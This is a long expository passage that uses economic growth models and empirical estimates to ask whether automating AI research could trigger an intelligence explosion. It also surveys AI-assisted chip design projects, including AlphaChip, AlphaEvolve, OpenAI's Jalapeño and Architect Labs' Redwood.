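Later writers took up Tyler's point that the loop runs through the whole economy. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from a book first published in 2016, quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam. Naam argued in 2010 that superhuman intelligence already existed in the form of large groups of people working together with computers and vast stores of knowledge. One of his examples was Intel, whose engineers use its faster chips to design the next ones.

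According to Naam, this feedback had not caused runaway growth. Percentage growth in Google's revenue, staff and number of servers had slowed, as it had at Intel and most other large technology companies. He concluded that negative feedback usually slows positive feedback.

However, company growth is a poor measure of the loop. Revenue can slow because a company already sells to most of its possible customers, while its engineers improve the product as fast as ever. Chip density kept doubling at about the usual rate after Intel became a large company. Naam's example still shows that a company can use its own products to improve them without escaping the ordinary limits on its growth.

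Vinding added that even a company like Intel contributes only modestly to the world economy and depends on it completely. People have always built the newest tools with the best existing ones, so machines that build better machines would continue an old pattern. Vinding argued that even with a million times as many agents writing software, other bottlenecks, such as making hardware and supplying energy, would soon appear. An intelligence explosion would therefore require explosive growth of the whole economy, and Vinding thought recent economic growth and slowing progress in hardware were reasons to doubt that this was coming.

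This is close to Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy, and it is a serious objection to equations in which everything speeds up together. But it leaves open how much a system could improve before it reached those limits. An AI that made itself a hundred times as capable on existing computers would change a great deal, even if it then had to wait for more chips and power stations to improve further.

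## Growth equations for when a loop speeds up, 1995 to 2026

Yudkowsky's 2008 equation described researchers who ran on the chips they designed, and its only limit was how fast they could think. Economists' equations for research also account for duplicated work, ideas that get harder to find, and inputs that researchers can't do without. In 2025 and 2026, several groups used these equations to work out when an AI system that helps build its successor would make progress speed up.

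The simplest equation for an improvement loop is:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the technology's current level, such as how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the pace. The exponent r, called the returns parameter, measures how strongly the rate of improvement depends on the current level.

If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year, whatever its level. If r is 1, a technology that is twice as good improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. If r is 2, it improves four times as fast. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

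| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 2 | 4 | 8 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 1.41 | 2 | 2.83 | No limit |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 years |

When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Yudkowsky's equation is the case r = 2. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation may still fit well for a while, as exponential growth fits an animal population until the population runs out of room.

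The value of r also depends on how people measure A. If a score doubles every year, r is 1. The logarithm of that score rises by the same amount every year, so its r is 0, although the system is the same. Ord's example is chess, where the standard Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Switching to the logarithm doesn't change whether a curve reaches infinity in a finite time, but values of r from different measures aren't comparable.

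### Jones's research equation

In 1995 the economist Charles I. Jones published an equation that explains where r might come from:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them multiplies the rate by only about 1.5 (2^0.6), because some researchers repeat one another's work or get in one another's way.

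The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the yearly percentage improvement falls to about 71% of its previous value each time A doubles. For a team of fixed size, r is 1 − β, so progress is slower than exponential whenever β is above zero.

Growth at a steady percentage rate therefore needs more and more researchers. If A grows steadily at rate g_A and the number of researchers at rate g_L, then:

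λ / β = g_A / g_L

This lets economists estimate λ/β from historical data without knowing λ or β separately. In the chip industry, for example, density doubled about five times for each doubling of the effective number of researchers, so the ratio was about five.

### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI systems can do everything human researchers do. If C is the computing power available to run them and A is how efficiently they use it, the amount of research labour is:

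L = CA

Doubling the efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, this is the simple equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

A small difference in β can decide the outcome. In both cases below, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

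| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | 7% longer |
| Time for 10 doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Time for 20 doublings | 11.2 years | 41.8 years |
| Time for all doublings | 14.9 years | No limit |

After two or three doublings, an observer could hardly tell the two cases apart. The chip industry's ratio of five would be far above the threshold, but it didn't make density double faster. A high ratio matters only if the technology supplies the research labour, and chips supplied only part of it, while people supplied the rest.

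Ord points out that an equation in which A is efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with no increase in each system's intelligence. If AI researchers can also make their successors more intelligent, progress might be faster.

### Estimates of the returns

Many papers use r for λ/β, which is better called the returns ratio to distinguish it from the exponent. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values differ. In the first case above, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2.

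In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares a new estimate of the ratio with earlier ones. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied both vision and language models. Daniel Eth and Davidson gave only a range.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of λ/β | Range |
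|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values well below it. The evidence slightly favours acceleration and is too imprecise to rule out the opposite.

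In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worked out what the higher estimates would imply. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's figures for three fields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the exponent r is 1.39. If efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. The same equation gives infinite efficiency less than two months later, which is impossible, so the tenfold figure comes from close to the point where the equation must fail.

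The average λ also looks too high. In Jones's equation λ shouldn't exceed 1, because duplicated work can only reduce what extra researchers add. At 1.40, doubling the researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. A likely explanation is that the estimate includes the effect of something else that grew along with the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew rapidly over the same period, which would make the returns look too high. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just below 1, though an estimate that held λ at 1 would probably give a lower β too.

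Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers as the people publishing papers in a field, which can leave out helpful work in neighbouring fields or include people who contributed little. Most estimates also cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so they miss gains from later training and better tools.

### The time a loop takes to go round

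All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain helped with the next immediately. Real loops advance in steps, because engineers have to train and test a new AI system before it can help build the next one, and a training run alone can take three months or more. In August 2026 Ord showed that a loop that advances in steps cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time each step takes shrinks towards zero.

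In the continuous equation with r = 2, k = 1 and a starting level of 1, the level reaches infinity after one year. Two other versions improve the system only at the end of each cycle. In the first, every cycle takes a year and adds A², the yearly growth rate in the continuous equation. In the second, the cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on, and each adds only 1.

| Cycles completed | Fixed cycle: time | Level | Halving cycle: time | Level |
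|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 2 | 1 year | 2 |
| 2 | 2 years | 6 | 1.5 years | 3 |
| 3 | 3 years | 42 | 1.75 years | 4 |
| 4 | 4 years | 1,806 | 1.875 years | 5 |
| 5 | 5 years | 3,263,442 | 1.938 years | 6 |
| 10 | 10 years | About 10²⁰⁸ | 1.998 years | 11 |

The fixed cycle produces enormous numbers, but after ten years the loop has turned only ten times, and each turn has added a finite amount. The halving cycles add up to two years:

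1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

Infinitely many turns therefore fit into two years, so adding 1 each turn is enough to pass any level within that time. Yudkowsky's doublings, each taking half as long as the last, form a loop of this kind. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had described a similar one in 1985.

The generation time also has to shrink fast enough. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, their total time has no limit, so the level never reaches infinity in a finite time, however much each generation adds. Even if the total time is finite, the level can reach infinity only if it has no ceiling.

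Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. Replacing today's chip-printing technology takes decades, and improving pretraining takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this changes so little of the whole system that the gains would probably soon run out. Ord expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the cycle, settle into a much faster exponential once the cycle can't get shorter, and level off as the technology approaches its limits. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, also expect frictions to bend such curves into an S shape, and say nobody knows when this would begin.

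Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without having an endpoint, as the fixed cycle shows. A continuous equation can do the same:

dA/dt = A ln A

Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it stays finite at every later date. In continuous models, growth that is faster than exponential but always finite occurs only in a narrow band between r = 1 and anything higher. In models with a minimum cycle length, it is the usual form of faster-than-exponential growth. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would show that progress was speeding up, but not that it would become infinite at a finite date. The distinction may be little comfort, because a steady tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into each year.

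Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a formula for how much the delay matters. Suppose that each improvement leads to R times as much improvement in the next cycle, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and that a cycle takes τ years. If R is above 1, extra research effort can speed up the amplification, but never beyond a rate of:

ln(R) / τ

If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes a year, gains can multiply by at most 1.5 a year. If the cycle takes three months, the limit is about 5 a year. Adding people or money doesn't change R in this model. A well-funded field can therefore progress quickly with R below 1, and a loop with R above 1 can be too slow to notice at first.

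Burtsev's model also bears on Tyler's argument that the loop runs through the whole economy. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each gain at one leads to 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.4 of a gain at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain amplification alone, but together they can, because each gain leads to a total of 1.1 further gains (R = 1.1).

### How many researchers can work at once

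Estimates of λ come from periods when the number of researchers grew gradually, but automation could increase that number suddenly and enormously. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If future systems could match expert researchers using the same number of tokens per task, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

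Under Jones's equation with λ = 0.6, a company that went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would immediately make progress about 250 times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that such extrapolation works. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design changes, install them and test them, probably several times.

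Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully happen at once, which better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the amount of AI labour, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technology itself improves, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. In the least favourable case, the ceiling rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, and automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Copies of one AI system may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records without years of training. That would raise the ceiling once, but further increases would need more research.

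### Complements and substitutes

Research takes more than labour. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments and data for training, and the result depends heavily on whether one input can replace another. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A standard formula for research effort F, with labour L and computing power for experiments K, is:

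F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) is the importance of computing power, and σ (sigma) measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. The two inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows how much effort rises if the weights are equal and only labour increases.

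| Increase in labour | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 times | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| No limit | 1 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

The column for σ = 0.5 matches Amdahl's law for a tool that helps with half a job. At σ near 0, extra labour adds nothing, as when a laboratory hires more chemists but has no more test tubes.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined this formula with a research equation like Jones's. With computing power fixed, the condition for explosive growth is:

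- λ > β if σ is above 1
- (1 − γ)λ > β if σ is 1
- β < 0 if σ is below 1

The earlier case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 meets only the condition for substitutes. At σ = 1 with equal weights, the left side is 0.3, so growth isn't explosive. The condition for complements is much stricter because it requires a negative β, which means that ideas get easier to find. A fixed team of people could then produce explosive growth without AI, and Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible.

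Data can be a complement in the same way. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can make their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. Biology often requires slow experiments, so progress could speed up in programming and hardly change in biology.

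### Whether computing power is the limit

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more a company increases its computing power per researcher in response, the higher σ must be.

In their simpler model σ was 2.58, which makes the inputs strong substitutes. Each time the price of computing power halved relative to that of labour, companies used about six times as much of it per researcher. But testing whether an idea works on the largest models may need experiments nearly as large as those models. The second model was therefore based on the number of experiments of that size a company could run. These had become more expensive as the largest models grew, and σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is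 statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value that low would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

The data are too weak to choose between the two. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The researchers also had no direct figures for most companies' experiments, so they assumed that each company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and the researchers accept that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, that 90% of its research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

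Improved efficiency alone wouldn't remove this limit. If a new method halves the compute needed both for an experiment and for training the largest models, developers will probably train larger models, and experiments near that size will be as scarce as before. Learning to predict results for large models from experiments a thousandth of the size would allow a thousand times as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this is a one-off gain that doesn't change the condition for an explosion. It could become a sustained loop only if AI researchers kept getting better at such predictions.

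Training could be a limit too. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that some new methods help large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, with T as the computing power for training, capability would be:

min(A, T) × T

Better methods would then help only until A caught up with T, after which capability would stay at T² until someone added computers. If past progress partly worked this way, estimates from years when T grew quickly are of little use for predicting a loop with fixed T.

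Most of the papers that find automation can outrun bottlenecks are about the human work that remains, not about experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and three co-authors found in 2026 that a sufficiently fast spread of automation could cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Their model automated research on both software and hardware, so it didn't hold computing power fixed. Tadepalli does hold it fixed, but counts only the computers that run AI researchers and leaves out those used for experiments and training. Both results show that the remaining human work need not stop the loop, but neither answers Whitfill and Wu's question about experiments, which is still open.

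AI companies could also relax the limit by spending their sales revenue on more computers, as chipmakers spent theirs on more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their full model but expect it to be slower than the software loop.

### Efficiency and capability

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

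Suppose that people have to do a share h of the tasks, and that tasks are complements. Even with unlimited AI labour on the other tasks, the most research that L people could achieve is:

L / h^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and Tadepalli's main estimate uses 0.61. With that value, the ceiling is about six times what the people could do alone when h is a half, and about 35 times when h is a quarter. The slow part still limits the whole, as in Amdahl's law, but the ceiling rises as AI takes over more of the slow part.

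An explosion therefore requires both efficiency and capability to grow quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less computing power, but the tasks left to people still slow progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

Tadepalli calculated separate returns ratios for efficiency and capability. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency grew by 0.92 a year and research staff by 0.86, which gives a ratio of 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli started from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli removed the part of the growth due to more computing power and assumed that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human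 work. The resulting ratio was 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

The 60% figure is probably the most doubtful. It comes from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test, and testers can't easily include projects that take a person many months. If real AI research contains more of these projects than the test does, each doubling would automate less of the remaining work.

In Tadepalli's simulations, which drew each input at random from its plausible range, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli says this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are partly judgements. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of cases, so it was the more likely bottleneck.

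### A threshold that companies could test

Cunningham and colleagues start from a more practical question: how much must a better AI system add to research for the loop to sustain its own acceleration? They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. When efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (the number e), a system gains about 6.5 points. They assume a returns ratio of 1, since both efficiency and research effort had been roughly tripling each year. Each point then has to raise research effort by about:

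1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15, or 15%

They estimate that the actual gain averaged about 9% per point between early 2025 and spring 2026, based on a fourfold speed-up spread over 16 points. The fourfold figure is Anthropic staff's own estimate and is probably too high. By this calculation, the loop was too weak to sustain acceleration in that period. But the later points probably added more than the earlier ones, so the current gain per point could be closer to the threshold.

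The threshold is also uncertain. Other estimates of efficiency growth range up to tenfold a year. At the highest rate, if research effort tripled, the returns ratio would be about 2.1 and the threshold only 7%, which is below the estimated gain.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might speed up only briefly. If AI can improve only some of the steps in training, the remaining steps soon limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. AI systems might also get better at designing algorithms, where a computer can check the result, much faster than at work that is harder to judge. AI research could then speed up while the rest of the economy changed much less. The equations also leave out political decisions, such as limits on data centres or on how quickly companies may release new systems.

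### Which data would tell the models apart

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up any field of research: the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Companies hold most of the data on all three.

Tadepalli finds that the most useful single figure to know would be how fast efficiency is improving in the most advanced models. Knowing it would remove about 45% of the uncertainty about whether the simulations end in an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Measuring efficiency separately for small and large models would also show how much of the gain depends on adding computers.

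Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If these times kept falling, growth could speed up for longer, and if they stopped falling, the models with an endpoint would no longer fit. To test for a ceiling on parallel work, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period separates the effect of duplicated work from that of ideas getting harder to find.

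To address the dispute over computing power, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and experimental computing power. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost nothing, researchers and computing power would be complements.

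They also propose a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability adds to researchers' productivity. A company could give some researchers the newest model and others an older one, then compare how much they achieve. This would be a small version of the counterfactual test that Yudkowsky could only imagine for Intel. It would measure how much a better model directly helps researchers, but a short trial inside one company would miss benefits that come through other companies or take several generations to appear.

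## AI in the design of AI chips, 2020 to 2026

Generation time matters especially when engineers have to manufacture a tool before they can use it. AI models run on chips, and since 2020 companies have used AI to help design some of those chips. A better chip can run more AI on the same electricity, and engineers can use some of that AI to design the next chip. Cray's group began the same improvement loop on the Univac 1103, but AI systems now also write parts of the design that engineers used to write.

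### From specification to data centre

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides chipmaking into thirteen stages, which the table combines into seven. The times for the design stages are rough because the stages overlap and their lengths depend heavily on the chip. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, an article by the analyst firm Futurum, puts most of these stages at several months each. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat*, an advanced chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, when the designers send the finished pattern to the factory.

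| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers decide what the chip should do, how fast, and on how much power | Several months |
| Logic | They describe the circuits in a hardware language, reusing or licensing many blocks | Several months |
| Verification | They check that the description does what they intended | Several months or more, and up to 70% of the project's effort |
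| Layout | Programs turn the description into gates, place them and wire them | Several months |
| Manufacture | A factory prints the pattern on silicon wafers | 8 to 12 weeks for the first chips, 3 to 4 months for ordinary wafers |
| Testing and revision | Engineers test real chips and often correct the design | Months for each new version |
| Deployment | Factories increase output, and data centres install the chips | A year or more for a large programme |

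All the work up to tape-out produces information, so faster AI could in principle shorten all of it. After tape-out, wafers go through thousands of processing steps in a factory. A company can pay for priority on its first wafers, but this saves only several weeks.

Better verification could save time before and after tape-out. A fault that verification misses can delay a chip by months, because the factory needs new masks (the plates that carry the pattern) and has to process new wafers. Wong and colleagues put the price of an advanced mask set at tens of millions of dollars.

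### Google's placement program

Google began with layout. In 2020 a team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to place a chip's large blocks, most of them memory. The program put one block at a time on a grid. A conventional method then arranged the small gates around the blocks, and the program received a score:

reward = −(wire length + a × congestion + b × density)

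Congestion measures how crowded the wires are, density measures how crowded the gates are, and the weights a and b set how much each counts. The program chose almost at random at first, then gradually favoured choices that had led to high scores. The score used quick estimates because calculating a layout's real speed and power takes much longer.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, a 2021 paper in Nature, reported that a Google program took under six hours to produce chip layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers, who needed months. Google had used the method on its next TPU, its own AI chip. The Google team found that training the program on earlier chip blocks first made it faster and better on new ones.

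Other researchers couldn't repeat the work exactly, because Google kept its chip designs and some of its code private. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the missing code and ran the program on public designs. A commercial program generally produced better layouts than Google's. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones, usually got better scores too. They also found that Google's code used starting positions from a commercial placement program and did worse without them.

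Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing power, stopped too early and tested older kinds of chip. The first objection is serious, since learning from experience was the method's main selling point. But Google had reported in its instructions for the public code that training from scratch on one test design matched the paper's results, so the critics had some reason to skip the earlier training.

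By then Google had named the program AlphaChip and used it on three generations of TPU. It placed 10 blocks in the first and 25 in the third, where Google reported wires about 6% shorter than in human layouts. So the program produces usable layouts, but it is harder to say how much better they are than a good commercial program's, because outsiders can't run the comparison on Google's designs.

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* says AlphaChip showed that chip layout can take hours instead of months. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, which Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded, so it has a reason to stress the time saved. Even if the figure is right, the chip arrives months earlier only if layout, rather than verification, was delaying the project.

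### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that improves computer code. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. This method works well when a computer can check the result quickly, as it can for many circuits.

Google gave AlphaEvolve an arithmetic circuit that TPU engineers had already heavily optimised, and the agent found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google planned to include the change in a coming chip. But the AlphaEvolve white paper (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) notes that synthesis software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would probably have had it without AlphaEvolve.

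The gains in software were larger. AlphaEvolve found better ways to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, which made that code 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These two figures imply that the code took up only about 5% of training:

0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.05

Even if AlphaEvolve had cut the code's running time to zero, training would have been only about 5% shorter. Google also reported that optimizing code this way took days of automated experiments, compared with months of work by engineers. A separate change to how Google assigns jobs to its computers recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Both changes worked on chips Google already had, so it didn't have to wait for new ones to be manufactured, but each is a one-off gain.

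### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own, has been made in silicon. It runs trained models but isn't designed to train new ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with Broadcom, which prepared the design for manufacturing.

Much of the coverage concerned how quickly the partners had worked. The summary at the top of OpenAI's announcement gives nine months "from design to production", but in the main text the nine months run only from initial design to tape-out. OpenAI invited Shan, Xie and Nanos to its laboratory, and their *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) gives a fuller timetable. It dates the start of design work to mid-2024 and puts the time from the first hiring to tape-out at about 16 months.

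| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the team |
| About February 2025 | The nine months that OpenAI counts begin |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Engineers begin testing real chips |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes test results, and a revised version is already in the factory |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to install the first systems |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned output arrives |

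Sixteen months is still faster than the usual two to three years, but AI was only one of the causes. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise and close work between its own hardware and software engineers. Futurum points out that Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging that joins the processor to its memory, partly through its work on Google's TPUs. OpenAI has no comparison with a similar team that worked without AI. A faster second chip would be better evidence, although a more experienced team should also be quicker.

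Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, has said that engineers start hundreds of agents to run verification and improve timing and area overnight. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of a problem, adjust the settings and try again. They work more like assistants to each engineer than like designers of the chip.

Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that AI reduced the area of two kinds of arithmetic unit by 8% and 10%. If those units filled half of the chip, the saving would be 4 to 5% of its total area. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the team used the space to add computing power. AI has also written code for the finished chip. For selected parts of one model, this code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

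In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak output as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests but didn't run the full set themselves. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin chips a fairer comparison, and found that Jalapeño still produced more output per megawatt than Rubin but about the same per dollar. The chip performs well, but these results don't establish how well it would have performed without AI, since most of its advantages come from an architecture that people chose.

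### Redwood and other designs made in weeks

AI did much more of the work on Redwood, the start-up Architect Labs' accelerator for robots and drones. Two human architects wrote a specification. *Redwood* (2026) reports that the company's AI system then produced everything below the specification in under two weeks: the hardware description, tests, formal proofs, built-in software and code for running AI models.

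No factory has made Redwood. It runs on an FPGA, a ready-made chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure to behave like a new design. Chip companies routinely use FPGAs to test software before their own chips arrive, so Redwood has reached a normal stage of development unusually quickly. An FPGA can show that the logic works on real AI models, but not how fast a manufactured version would run, how much power it would use or what share of the chips would work.

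Redwood's comparison with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano is a projection. Architect Labs used measurements from an FPGA running at 250 MHz to estimate how the design would perform if Samsung manufactured it, then compared that estimate with a real Jetson (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*). The projected chip had 1.75 times the Jetson's throughput and used about 47% less power. That same week, Nvidia announced a successor to the Jetson for the first half of 2027, so a manufactured Redwood would probably face a stronger rival.

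The tests covered 95% of each block, and Architect Labs reported no faults when it moved the design to the FPGA. But coverage measures how much of a design the tests exercised, and a test can exercise a circuit without detecting a wrong result. Wong and colleagues add that the last tenth of the cases can take weeks, because engineers have to write tests for rare combinations of events. Independent tests on a manufactured chip would be better evidence that the design works than a higher coverage figure.

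When the architects changed the specification, the system rebuilt, rechecked and reloaded the hardware within 48 hours. 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcement, reports that runs on the whole chip took longer because conventional design software was slow, an exception that the paper's abstract leaves out. Older tools were therefore already delaying the agents, though faster computers can shorten such delays. Nvidia reported that two widely used verification programs ran 1.5 times as fast on its new Vera processors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If engineers spent a fifth of their schedule waiting for such programs, this would shorten the schedule by about 7%.

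Qwen, an openly available AI model, also helped design the next version of Redwood while running on Redwood itself. The developers call this "an early step toward recursive self-improvement", which seems fair. The experiment shows that a chip can run a model that helps design its successor, but not that Redwood sped up the process, because Qwen could have made the same suggestions while running on an Nvidia chip.

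Other projects have got through the early stages just as quickly. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing AI agents went from an empty code repository to tape-out in five weeks of evenings and weekends. The design went onto a shared production run, in which a factory makes many people's small chips together. In November 2026 another start-up announced Frostbite, a processor whose architecture AI agents had designed. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor in tests before manufacture. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people had chosen 25 test programs, and the agents could use ten of them to tune their designs. On the other 15, the advantage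 fell to 3.83 times, so some of the gain was specific to the tuning programs, but most of it carried over.

### How much faster design can shorten the schedule

Jalapeño's dates allow Amdahl's law to be applied to a real chip. The chip taped out in November 2025, and most of its output should arrive about 24 months later. Suppose a similar project without AI would have taken 24 months to reach tape-out, the fast end of the usual range, and another 24 months to deliver most of its output.

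| Time to tape-out | Time from tape-out to most of the output | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months, the assumed normal time | 24 months | 48 months | 1 |
| 16 months, Jalapeño from the first hiring | 24 | 40 | 1.2 times |
| 9 months, by OpenAI's count | 24 | 33 | 1.45 times |
| Half a month, Redwood's pace | 24 | 24.5 | 1.96 times |
| No time at all | 24 | 24 | 2 times |

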